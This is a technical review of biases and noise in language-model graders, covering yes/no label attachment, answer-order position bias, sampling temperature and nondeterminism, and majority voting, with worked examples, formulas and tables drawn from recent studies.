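GPT-5.6-Luna's attachment of +0.42 means that it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a consistent model. Its apparent contrast was only −0.08, with a 95% interval that includes zero, so it would pass an ordinary flipped-question check. That check combines every effect of answering "yes" into one number, so a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" can offset each other and bring the number close to zero. Printing the options in both orders would not separate the two tendencies, because "yes" would still always mean the affirmative verdict.

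Huang repeated the test in the same study with five pairs of labels, including numerals, plus and minus signs, and Chinese words for yes and no. Luna leaned toward the affirmative verdict with every pair at all three levels of reasoning effort.

It is less clear whether two opposed pulls cancel in Luna's plain yes-or-no answers. If they did, Luna should avoid affirmative words used as labels. But it showed almost no pull in either direction with the Chinese words (+0.02), and it leaned towards "I do" over "I do not" (+0.29). Alternatively, the attachment may arise partly when a model has to translate its verdict into an assigned label. In that case, the ordinary check gives a fair account of Luna's plain yes-or-no answers but does not predict its answers in other formats.

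Luna's result also depends on how the question is reversed. In a further experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb. For the bakery, the pair might be "Should Dana tell the owner about Luis?" and "Should Dana keep Luis's name to herself?" With rewritten questions, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 (with an interval that includes zero), and its apparent contrast grew from −0.08 to −0.35. This check would have detected a bias in Luna that the one-word check missed. The two Claude models in this experiment, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, leaned heavily towards "no" under both designs.

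Twenty of the 23 configurations had at least one form of bias larger than 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons. The forms of bias differed too much between models for any standard adjustment to work.

### Why easy cases hide the bias

A model's bias shows up mainly on dilemmas where it is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

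Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's stance on a dilemma, $\theta$, runs from −1 to 1 and comes from separate questions in which the model rated how acceptable each course was. The size of the pull is $m$, and $s$ describes how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. If a model has $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.3$, the two probabilities are 73% and 27% on a dilemma where its stance is 0, so the measured bias is 0.46. Where its stance is 0.9, they are 98% and 88%, so the measured bias is only 0.10, although the pull is the same.

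A low average bias can therefore mean either that the word and its position have little effect on a model's answers or that the questions were easy for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias from the word or its position, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a low average bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas.

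Huang tested the curve on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5. The curve predicted an average word bias of −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. Its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of 0.20, so it is more useful for explaining averages than for correcting single answers.

If graders behave similarly, a rubric line such as "States clearly what Dana should do" would reveal little, because the bakery answer plainly meets it. A test would need lines like the one about Luis.

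Reasoning before answering reduced the largest surface biases. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's apparent contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. But more reasoning effort did not always help. GPT-5.4 mini's contrast was +0.01 with no reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's contrast barely changed, though its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Models also don't always reason when asked to, and Sonnet 5 at low effort produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls. Huang found the largest word and position biases when graders replied with a single word and no reasoning, as the non-reasoning models in *ProfBench* do.

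### Letting a second model read the decision

If the answer options cause the bias, one remedy is to remove them. Huang had the models say in their own words what they would do. A second model classified each answer as choosing the cost-benefit action, choosing the rule-keeping action, or not clearly committing to either. It did not judge whether the decision was right.

Two transcribing models, one Claude and one GPT, each read the 23,035 free-text replies from 21 configurations. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored (Cohen's kappa 0.985). All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to anything, never about whether it chose the cost-benefit course or the rule. Nearly half of them came from one dilemma about an endowment.

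Huang also tested whether the transcriptions depended on the prompt. The table shows how many transcriptions changed in each test. For the repeats, it counts the replies whose three readings were not all the same.

| Change | Claude transcriber | GPT transcriber |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options swapped | 2 of 2,269 | 9 of 2,304 |
| Neutral labels | 2 of 1,130 | 3 of 1,152 |
| Same prompt repeated | 5 of 2,273 | 17 of 2,304 |

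No change turned one course into the other. The decisions recorded this way also matched the models' ratings of the two courses well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations.

These verdicts are far steadier than those the graders of general answers gave when researchers reworded their instructions, but transcription is a much easier task. It is easy to see that one bakery answer tells Dana to name Luis and the other tells her not to. Whether the first answer considers what Luis stands to lose is a question of degree, closer to deciding whether a vague reply amounts to a commitment, which is where the transcribers disagreed. Huang relabelled 120 replies, mostly hard cases, without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the Claude transcriber on 88% and with the GPT transcriber on 78%. When Huang labelled 25 of them again, 88% of the new labels matched the first ones.

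The protocol may still be useful in criterion grading. The grading model could first write down what the answer says about Luis, and a second model could convert that statement into "met" or "not met". This would remove the yes-or-no format from the first step, although the grading model could still misread the answer.

### Do graders show the same biases?

Huang's models chose between courses of action. They may lean the same way when deciding whether an answer meets a criterion, but this is an inference.

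The closest direct test is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is separate from the similarly titled MT-Bench study. It used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health advice, with answers by two models, Gemma and LLaMA. A third model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and people inspected the rewrites. Each answer stayed the same, so the verdict should have reversed, but it did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% of those with LLaMA's.

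Those figures are strikingly low, but they probably make the error look larger than it is, because opposing criteria are not always exact negations of each other. An answer that recommends silence meets neither "advises Dana to tell the owner" nor "advises Dana to lie to the owner", so "not met" would be correct both times. The percentages also cannot show whether a verdict stayed the same because the grader favoured a word, favoured a verdict, or failed to take in the new criterion.

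*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving graders of Korean customer-support dialogues the same requirement in equivalent affirmative and negated forms. When a grader's verdict changes between the two forms, one of the verdicts must be wrong, so the rate of such changes puts a lower limit on error without any human labels. Negation reduced agreement far more when the rubric was in Korean than when it was in English. In one example, the grader correctly identified the relevant behaviour but applied the negated rule backwards. Reading its explanation would not have exposed the mistake. Negation causes trouble for people too. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that answering "yes" to a "don't you agree" question may not clearly signal agreement.

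The example verdicts in a prompt can also push a real grader towards "yes". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) examined a grader of answers to questions about videos. Its prompt included a few examples with verdicts. When three quarters of those verdicts were "yes", the grader accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than human raters did. When three quarters were "no", its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of theirs.

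Pointwise graders show a related weakness. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rating scale but kept the description of each level. The resulting scores were then converted back to the original scale. In most of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, they agreed with the original scores less than two identical runs agreed with each other, and in the rest they agreed no more than that.

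None of these tests used moral answers or separated all the influences that Huang did. A version for the bakery rubric would pair "Does the answer consider what Luis stands to lose?" with "Does the answer leave out what Luis stands to lose?", print the options in both orders, and use letters as well as words. Considering something and leaving it out are closer to opposites than approving and opposing are, so if a grader answered "yes" to both questions, indecision would be an unlikely explanation.

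## The order of two answers in a pairwise comparison

Zheng and colleagues reported in their 2023 MT-Bench paper that the order of the two answers in a pairwise prompt can affect the verdict. The usual check is to swap the answers and grade them again.

### Running an order swap

Take the two bakery answers, one telling Dana to be truthful and the other telling her to name nobody. The swap has four steps:

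1. Print the truth-telling answer first, labelled A, and the silence answer second, labelled B. Record the verdict.
2. Exchange the two answers, but leave the instructions, labels and settings as they were. Record the new verdict.
3. Translate both verdicts from letters into answers. In the second run, "A" is a vote for silence.
4. Compare the two.

The third step matters because a grader that returns "A" both times looks consistent in the log but has contradicted itself.

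| Verdict with truth-telling first | Verdict with silence first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | truth-telling wins twice |
| B | A | silence wins twice |
| A | A | first place wins twice |
| B | B | second place wins twice |
| tie | tie | tie both times |
| tie | A or B | one tie, one win (or the reverse) |

Swapping the two answers cannot distinguish a grader's bias toward the label A from a bias toward first place, because the first answer is labeled A in both runs. Huang separated the effect of a word from that of its printed place by varying both, and a pairwise test could do the same with two extra runs in which the first answer is labeled B. Without those runs, "position bias" refers to the combined effect of place and label.

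### Why one order is not enough

A simple model shows what each order contributes:

$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(q + \beta)$$

Here $q$ is the quality gap, or how strongly the grader favours the first answer for its content, and $\beta$ is the position effect, which is positive if the grader tends to favour whichever answer comes first. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $q$ but does not change $\beta$. An answer with an advantage of $q$ therefore wins with probability $\sigma(q+\beta)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(q-\beta)$ when it comes second.

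Suppose the grader slightly prefers the truth-telling answer ($q = 0.4$) and also favours whichever answer comes first ($\beta = 0.9$). The truth-telling answer then wins 79% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. An unbiased grader with a strong preference for the truth-telling answer ($q = 1.3$, $\beta = 0$) would also choose it 79% of the time when it comes first, as would a grader with no preference between the answers but a strong bias towards the first ($q = 0$, $\beta = 1.3$). *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that data from a single order can reveal only the sum of the two terms, however much data there is.

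In log-odds, the 79% is 1.3, which is the quality gap plus the position effect, and the 38% is −0.5, which is the quality gap minus the position effect. Half the sum of the two values gives a quality gap of 0.4, and half their difference gives a position effect of 0.9.

Graders usually return verdicts instead of probabilities, but counts of the outcomes carry the same information. If the two runs are independent and the grader never returns a tie, the example gives these shares:

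| Outcome | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-telling wins twice | 30% | 36% |
| Silence wins twice | 13% | 16% |
| First place wins twice | 49% | 24% |
| Second place wins twice | 8% | 24% |

The last column is a warning against treating every contradiction as position bias. A grader with no bias at all would still contradict itself on 48% of swaps here, simply because its preference is weak and its verdicts are random. The sign of position bias is the imbalance between the two kinds of contradiction. Under the model,

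$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{first place wins twice}}{\text{second place wins twice}}$$

The quality gap cancels out of this ratio, so a team can pool swaps from many dilemmas if the position effect is about the same for all of them.

### Three graders with the same lean

Zhang and colleagues had three graders compare pairs of news summaries, not moral answers, in both orders. The graders ran at temperature zero, could return a tie, and replied with a single letter.

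| Grader | First place won twice | Second place won twice | $\beta$ fitted by Zhang and colleagues | $\beta$ from the two counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.14 | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −4.70 | −3.34 |

The fitted values are twice the published ones because the scale used here is twice as large. The values in the last column come from the counting formula, which also holds when the grader can return ties.

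All three graders favour the summary shown second. The fitted values imply that, when two summaries are equally good and ties are excluded, the second wins 55% of the time with DeepSeek, 76% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Haiku. The two estimates for Haiku differ because the count formula relies on only one case in which the summary shown first won both times. By either estimate, the order decides nearly every comparison Haiku makes.

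DeepSeek seems to have a small but real bias, because if the two kinds of contradiction were equally likely, a split as uneven as the observed 68 to 38 would occur less than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as negligible because the range of plausible values includes zero.

Yagubyan found a preference for the first answer, so graders don't all favour the second. The single-letter format may also have enlarged the effect, since Huang found that position bias was strongest in one-word replies. A team therefore has to measure the position bias of its own grader with its own prompt.

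### Close answers and temperature

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested thirteen graders on 650 general questions. Each question had six answers, and the graders compared all fifteen pairs in both orders. Their measure, Intra-Pair Instability, is the share of pairs on which a grader's verdict changes when the order is reversed, including changes from a win to a tie.

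The questions came with two sets of answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one capable model wrote all six, so their quality was similar. The table shows instability in per cent for five of the thirteen graders and for people:

| Grader | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
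| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| Human annotators | 14.5 | 33.2 |

Every grader was much less stable on the hard set. The model above predicts this, since a position effect can overturn a preference only if the preference is weaker than the effect. General ability is a poor guide to stability, as the small Qwen3-4B was more stable than GPT-5-Chat on both sets. All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer graders may do better.

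The human row is not quite comparable with the models' results. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that no one would remember an earlier choice. The human figures therefore include disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

Instability reflects both position bias and random noise, and the temperature results help to separate them. Feng and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On the hard set, the smaller model's instability stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%, and the larger model's between 40.5% and 41.5%. If random sampling caused most of the contradictions, they should have become more common as the temperature rose.

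A second check supports the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues had a grader judge 800 pairs 20 times each, and concluded that a single verdict matches the most common one at least 97% of the time. At that rate, random departures from the most common verdict in either order could affect at most about 6% of pairs, far less than the share that were unstable in the hard set. The comparison is rough because the 800 pairs may have been easier on average than those in the hard set.

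Lowering the temperature can make a grader reverse its verdict more often when the two answers swap places. For a grader that replies with one token, temperature divides the log-odds, so the probability becomes $\sigma((q+\beta)/T)$. With $q = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the answer shown first wins in both orders 49% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.1. Within each order, the grader would almost always give the same verdict, so a team that reran only one order would conclude that it was reliable.

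### Moral vignettes in both orders

None of the swaps described so far used moral material. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used it, but had models judge wrongdoing directly rather than grade answers. The models read two one-sentence vignettes and chose the morally worse situation. Each vignette showed a violation of one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. Wasson and colleagues built six sets of the 21 possible pairs of principles, ranging from the most severe violations to the mildest.

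They showed each pair to five models in both orders and read the probabilities each model gave to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than sampling a verdict. This removed sampling noise, so any difference between the orders came from the order itself or from the labels, which stayed with the positions when the answers were swapped.

The test was whether a model's choices were transitive. If betraying a friend is worse than defying a parent, and defying a parent is worse than cheating at a game, then betraying a friend should be worse than cheating at a game. Choices that pass this test for every group of three principles form a ranking.

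Testing five models on six sets each gave 30 comparisons between orders. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking or which groups of three broke the rule. In eight, it changed whether the choices formed a ranking. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six sets, DeepSeek for one, and Llama 4, Gemini and Grok for none.

Reversing one of the 21 choices is enough to change a ranking of seven principles, so the figure of 26 out of 30 doesn't mean that order decided most choices. If every choice had the same independent chance of being reversed, a chance of about 9% would be enough to alter 26 sets in 30. Some of the changes were much larger than a single reversal would produce. In Grok's fourth set, violations of physical care went from the worst kind to the second least bad when the order changed, and most of the other principles also moved.

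Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over the six sets and both orders. This gave four of the five models a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging over severity also contributed to this, so the result doesn't prove that averaging over order alone creates a spurious ranking, but it does show that a team should look at the two orders separately before merging them.

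These models answered without reasoning, and one-sentence vignettes are much shorter than free-text answers. A longer answer gives a grader more content to weigh, which could reduce the effect of order, or could make the comparison harder and increase it. Swapping the order of answers in pairs such as the two bakery answers would show which happens with a given grader.

### What the remedies cost

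The table applies the common remedies to the worked example, in which an unbiased grader would choose the truth-telling answer 60% of the time. The middle column gives the number of grader calls needed to compare ten answers to one dilemma.

| Remedy | Calls | Share for truth-telling |
|---|---|---|
| Show each pair once, in random order | 45 | 58% on average |
| Use both orders and average | 90 | 58% |
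| Use both orders and drop disagreements | 90 | 69% |
| Fit $\beta$ and remove it | 45 to 90 | 60%, if the model holds |
| Grade each answer alone | 10 | no equivalent |

Averaging 79% and 38% gives 58%. The average always favours the same answer as the grader's underlying preference, but position bias pulls it towards 50%. The pull is slight here, but for a strongly biased grader with $\beta = 3$, the average falls to 52%, which makes real differences between answers hard to tell from noise. If a team needs only an overall win rate, randomising the order gives the same expected result with half as many calls, but it doesn't show which verdicts depended on placement.

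Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, identify another problem with averages. Many leaderboards convert win rates into one score per competitor, assuming that the gaps between competitors add up. Suppose three answers are spaced one point apart, so the best leads the worst by two points, and the grader has $\beta = 2$. The averaged win rates then imply a gap of 0.45 between each neighbouring pair and 1.05 between the best and worst. No three scores can have those gaps, because the two smaller gaps add up to 0.90.

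Calling disagreements ties gives exactly the same share as averaging if a tie counts as half a win for each answer. The two methods differ only when the team drops the ties. The share then comes out too high, because an answer has to win in both orders to count. Dropping ties would also discard 57% of the pairs in the example. Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, which is 91% of the dataset if the count covers all 1,000 pairs.

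A tie created by this rule also means something different from a tie that the grader returns. The grader may rate two pieces of advice to Dana as equally good, or it may just have picked whichever came first both times. Zhang and colleagues show that one cannot tell from forced choices between two answers how often a rater would have called a tie. The prompt should therefore allow ties, and the records should list returned ties separately from disagreements between the two orders.

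Fitting the position effect removes the pull towards one half. Cai and colleagues jointly estimate a score for each competing item and a position effect, $\beta$, for each grader. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 graders on three benchmarks of general human preferences, with each pair shown in both orders.

Their method doesn't need every pair in both orders. Take three answers X, Y and Z with scores $x$, $y$ and $z$, and compare X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, printing the first-named answer first each time. The log-odds add up to

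$$(x - y + \beta) + (y - z + \beta) + (z - x + \beta) = 3\beta$$

The scores cancel around a closed loop of comparisons, which leaves the position effect, even though no pair appeared in both orders. This method fails for a common benchmark design that compares every model with the same baseline and always puts the baseline first. Those comparisons form no closed loop, so a strong baseline produces the same results as a grader that favours the first answer.

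Fitting relies on the model's assumption that a grader has the same position effect for everything it reads, but the effect might be larger for a dilemma about assisted dying than for one about bread. Estimates can also be wrong even when the model is correct. Zhang and colleagues simulated a grader with a position effect of 2.0 on their scale, and their method estimated it at 1.40. The corrected scores still reflect the grader's own preferences, so Cai and colleagues add a second step that adjusts the scores towards a small set of human comparisons.

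Using several graders may not remove order bias. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, two graders with opposite biases corrected each other well. But their three real graders all favoured the answer shown second, so combining those verdicts would leave much of the bias in place.

Fixing the criteria in advance helps somewhat. Feng and colleagues suspected that graders change their standards from one pair to the next. When they had a grader write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, instability fell by 16.1%. In the bakery dilemma, the grader would decide how much Luis's job matters before seeing either answer. Most of the instability remained, so a fixed rubric cannot replace swapping the answer order.

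Grading each answer alone eliminates the order problem and takes by far the least computation, but it may change the verdicts. Feng and colleagues compared the winners implied by separate scores with those chosen in direct comparisons. The two methods agreed on 46% to 78% of pairs in the easy set, depending on the grader, and on no more than 42% in the hard set for any grader. Part of the gap probably arises because coarse scales give two similar answers the same score, while a direct comparison picks a winner.

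Agreement was especially low on safety questions, probably the category closest to moral ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two methods agreed on only 34% of safety pairs in the easy set, compared with 72% to 80% in the other four categories. Scoring answers separately also reintroduces the sensitivity to wording that Bellibatlu and colleagues found in five-point ratings.

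## Sampling temperature and repeated runs

A grader can return different verdicts on the same answer even when the prompt stays the same. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random. The rest comes from the way computers do arithmetic.

### From token probabilities to a verdict

For each next token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by the temperature $T$ and turns the results into probabilities:

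$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scaled logits, so the most likely token is sampled more often, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Because division by zero is undefined, software handles a temperature of zero by picking the token with the highest logit.

Suppose a grader replies with one token to the rubric line about Luis, and at a temperature of 1 that token is "met" 70% of the time and "not met" otherwise:

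| Temperature | Chance of "met" | Flip rate over many runs | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% | 6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The case is equally borderline in every row. A low temperature hides the grader's uncertainty without reducing it.

If the grader writes an explanation before its verdict, temperature affects every token of the explanation, so the verdict at a temperature of zero may differ from the most common verdict at 1. For example, the explanation might have a 40% chance of opening with Luis's chance to own up, which leads to "met", and a 30% chance each of opening with his job or his income, which both lead to "not met". The grader would then return "not met" in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1, but "met" in every run at zero, because it would always choose the most likely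 opening.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, use the term "fixed randomness" for the problem that a verdict that repeats perfectly may still be a single, unrepresentative draw. They had three small open models pick the best of five answers to 55 general questions, 100 times each at five temperatures. Their reliability coefficient, McDonald's omega, was 1 at a temperature of zero and between 0.42 and 0.80 at the other temperatures. For Llama 3 8B on MT-Bench questions, it was higher at a temperature of 1 (0.59) than at 0.25 (0.42). Runs should become more alike as temperature falls, so omega is probably a poor measure of noise here. It suits numerical scores, but these verdicts were letters.

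### Why temperature zero can still vary

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so adding them in a different order can shift the logits slightly.

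*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes a common explanation for why a model's outputs change between runs, which is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions in parallel and its cores finish in an unpredictable order. The operations that produce a model's output normally add numbers in a fixed order. When the same GPU repeats a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results are identical to the last bit.

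An essay from Thinking Machines Lab attributes differences between repeated runs at temperature zero to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the additions. The essay demonstrates this by multiplying one row of numbers alone and then as part of a larger batch, which gives different results. A verdict at temperature zero can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

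Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output, even when the model always takes the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9%, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The outputs of reasoning models diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Using 32-bit numbers made outputs much more reproducible. The 2025 study did not test models on grading.

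A rounding error changes a token only when the top two candidates are almost tied. A grader that replies with one word is therefore at risk only on very close cases, while one that writes 200 words before giving its grade has many more near-ties. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small differences in early tokens grew into different chains of reasoning.

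These experiments show that batch size and hardware can change a model's output at temperature zero. Users of a hosted grader cannot see its batches or machines, so they cannot tell whether either caused a particular change of verdict. Expert routing is another suspected cause. Many large models contain subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If a server limits how many tokens an expert accepts, other users' requests could push some of the grader's tokens to different experts. Confirming this for any given grader would require evidence from the provider's servers.

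One remedy is to keep the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that Thinking Machines Lab's version makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower and that results can still differ between GPU designs. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can do this, but customers of a hosted model depend on the provider. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found perfect repeatability at temperature zero with models running on their own pair of GPUs, where no other users' requests could alter the batch.

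### Fifty repeats of the same comparison

Yagubyan measured how often two small OpenAI graders changed their verdicts on 29 pairs of general answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. Each grader compared every pair 50 times at a temperature of 1 and 10 times at a temperature of 0.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate at temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
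| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs with no flips | 11 | 14 |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The counts of pairs with no flips come from the item-by-item results, since the paper's own summary gives 8 and 10.

Few pairs had a flip rate near the overall mean of 13.6%. The rate averaged 2.9% on the 14 steadiest pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. The highest rate was 56%, which was possible because the graders could also return a tie. On that pair, the most common of the three verdicts came up in only 22 of 50 runs.

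On the two ethics pairs, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had flip rates of 16% and 38%. Two pairs are far too few to support a general claim about moral grading, but they show that graders can differ in how consistently they judge the same pair of moral answers.

Both graders come from one provider, and flip rates would probably be lower for a benchmark whose answers are less closely matched.

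The graders also scored each answer separately 50 times on a ten-point scale. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the 95% margin on a single score is about 1.2 points either way. The average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Detecting a gap of 0.36 would take about 22 scores of each answer.

Yagubyan concludes that pairwise verdicts make weak differences look decisive, because the graders often picked a clear winner between answers with nearly equal scores. That may be right, but the scores averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for them to reflect a real preference.

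Switching from the first prompt template to the second changed 5 of the 20 majority verdicts (two graders on ten pairs). The templates differ in more than wording. The first lists four qualities, including correctness and completeness, and asks for a label, while the second asks the grader to think step by step about which answer better satisfies the request. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because each majority came from only 20 runs. When a grader is almost evenly split on a pair, two sets of 20 runs can produce different majorities under the same template.

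### Does "A" mean a position or an answer?

GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was A for 21 of the 29 pairs, which Yagubyan reports as a bias towards the answer shown first. One table in the paper defines A as the answer shown first, but the limitations section identifies it as the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. These definitions conflict because, according to the method section, the answers were shown in random order on each run.

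The item-by-item results suggest that A refers to a particular answer rather than to whichever answer came first. Of the 58 flip rates, 25 are exactly zero (21 for A and four for B), and both graders chose B in every run of the same reasoning task. A steady preference for one answer explains this pattern much more easily than a steady preference for one position. If A meant the first position and the order was random, a grader that always preferred the same answer would return A in about half the runs, for a flip rate near 50%. It could reach 0% only by always choosing the same position, whatever the answers said.

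If the answer order was random, the 21 majorities may reflect GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own writing, a possibility that Yagubyan raises. If the order was not random, the effects of position and authorship cannot be separated. Either way, the study is weak evidence that some graders favour whichever answer comes first.

The random order also makes the results at temperature zero harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 pairs, and on one of them its flip rate was 50%. Yagubyan suggests that numerical variation on the provider's servers is the likely cause. But a grader whose position bias outweighs its preference would also change its verdict whenever the order changed, with a flip rate of about 50%. Repeating the runs in a fixed order would distinguish between the two explanations.

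### Graders that repeat their mistakes

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers on general benchmarks, always at temperature zero. They ran each comparison three to five times for 17 of the graders, with caching off so that the software could not return a stored reply.

On MT-Bench, an average of 3.1% of verdicts differed from the grader's most common verdict. The average was 5.0% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The table shows five of the graders. Position lean is the distance between 50% and answer A's share of wins, with every pair shown in both orders.

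| Grader | Agreement between runs (MT-Bench) | Position lean in points (MT-Bench) | Kappa with correct labels (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 1.3 | 0.372 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 graders and had the largest position lean of all 21. GPT-5.4-mini was among the least repeatable but had almost no overall lean.

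Norman and colleagues describe the agreement figures as Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, but the figures look more like raw agreement with no correction for chance. When one of three runs differs from the majority, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so raw disagreement should be about twice the share of verdicts that differ from the majority. The published figures fit that ratio closely.

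The position leans that Norman and colleagues measured apply only to the prompt they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned by only 4.1 points in their study, but when Zhang and colleagues had it compare news summaries and reply with a single letter, the order of the summaries decided nearly all its verdicts. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited reasoning where they could, so graders that reason at length may behave differently.

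The study's main finding is that raw agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the cause, cannot explain most of this gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 0.849. With three equally common labels, correcting for chance would reduce that to about 0.77, far above the reported kappa of 0.511. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties. Kappa appears to include them, and if it does, much of the gap comes from graders failing to recognise ties.

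A grader can also give the same score on every run and still differ greatly from human opinion. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small local models score 300 general answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people rated the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
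| Average excess over human rating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable grader was further from the human ratings. The human raters agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them does not explain the gap. The answers came from GPT-2, a very small and dated model. If most of them were poor, the narrow range of quality could have lowered the correlations, but it would not explain why Llama's scores were 23 points too high. Tiwari does not report the graders' temperature, so a low setting may explain their consistency.

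### What a majority vote recovers

Running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random noise. If each run independently gives the grader's usual verdict with probability $p$, and only two verdicts are possible, the majority of an odd number of runs $n$ matches the usual verdict with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each of three independent runs matches with probability $p = 0.8$, all three match with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and exactly two match with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The probability that at least two match is therefore about 90%.

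| Usual verdict in one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

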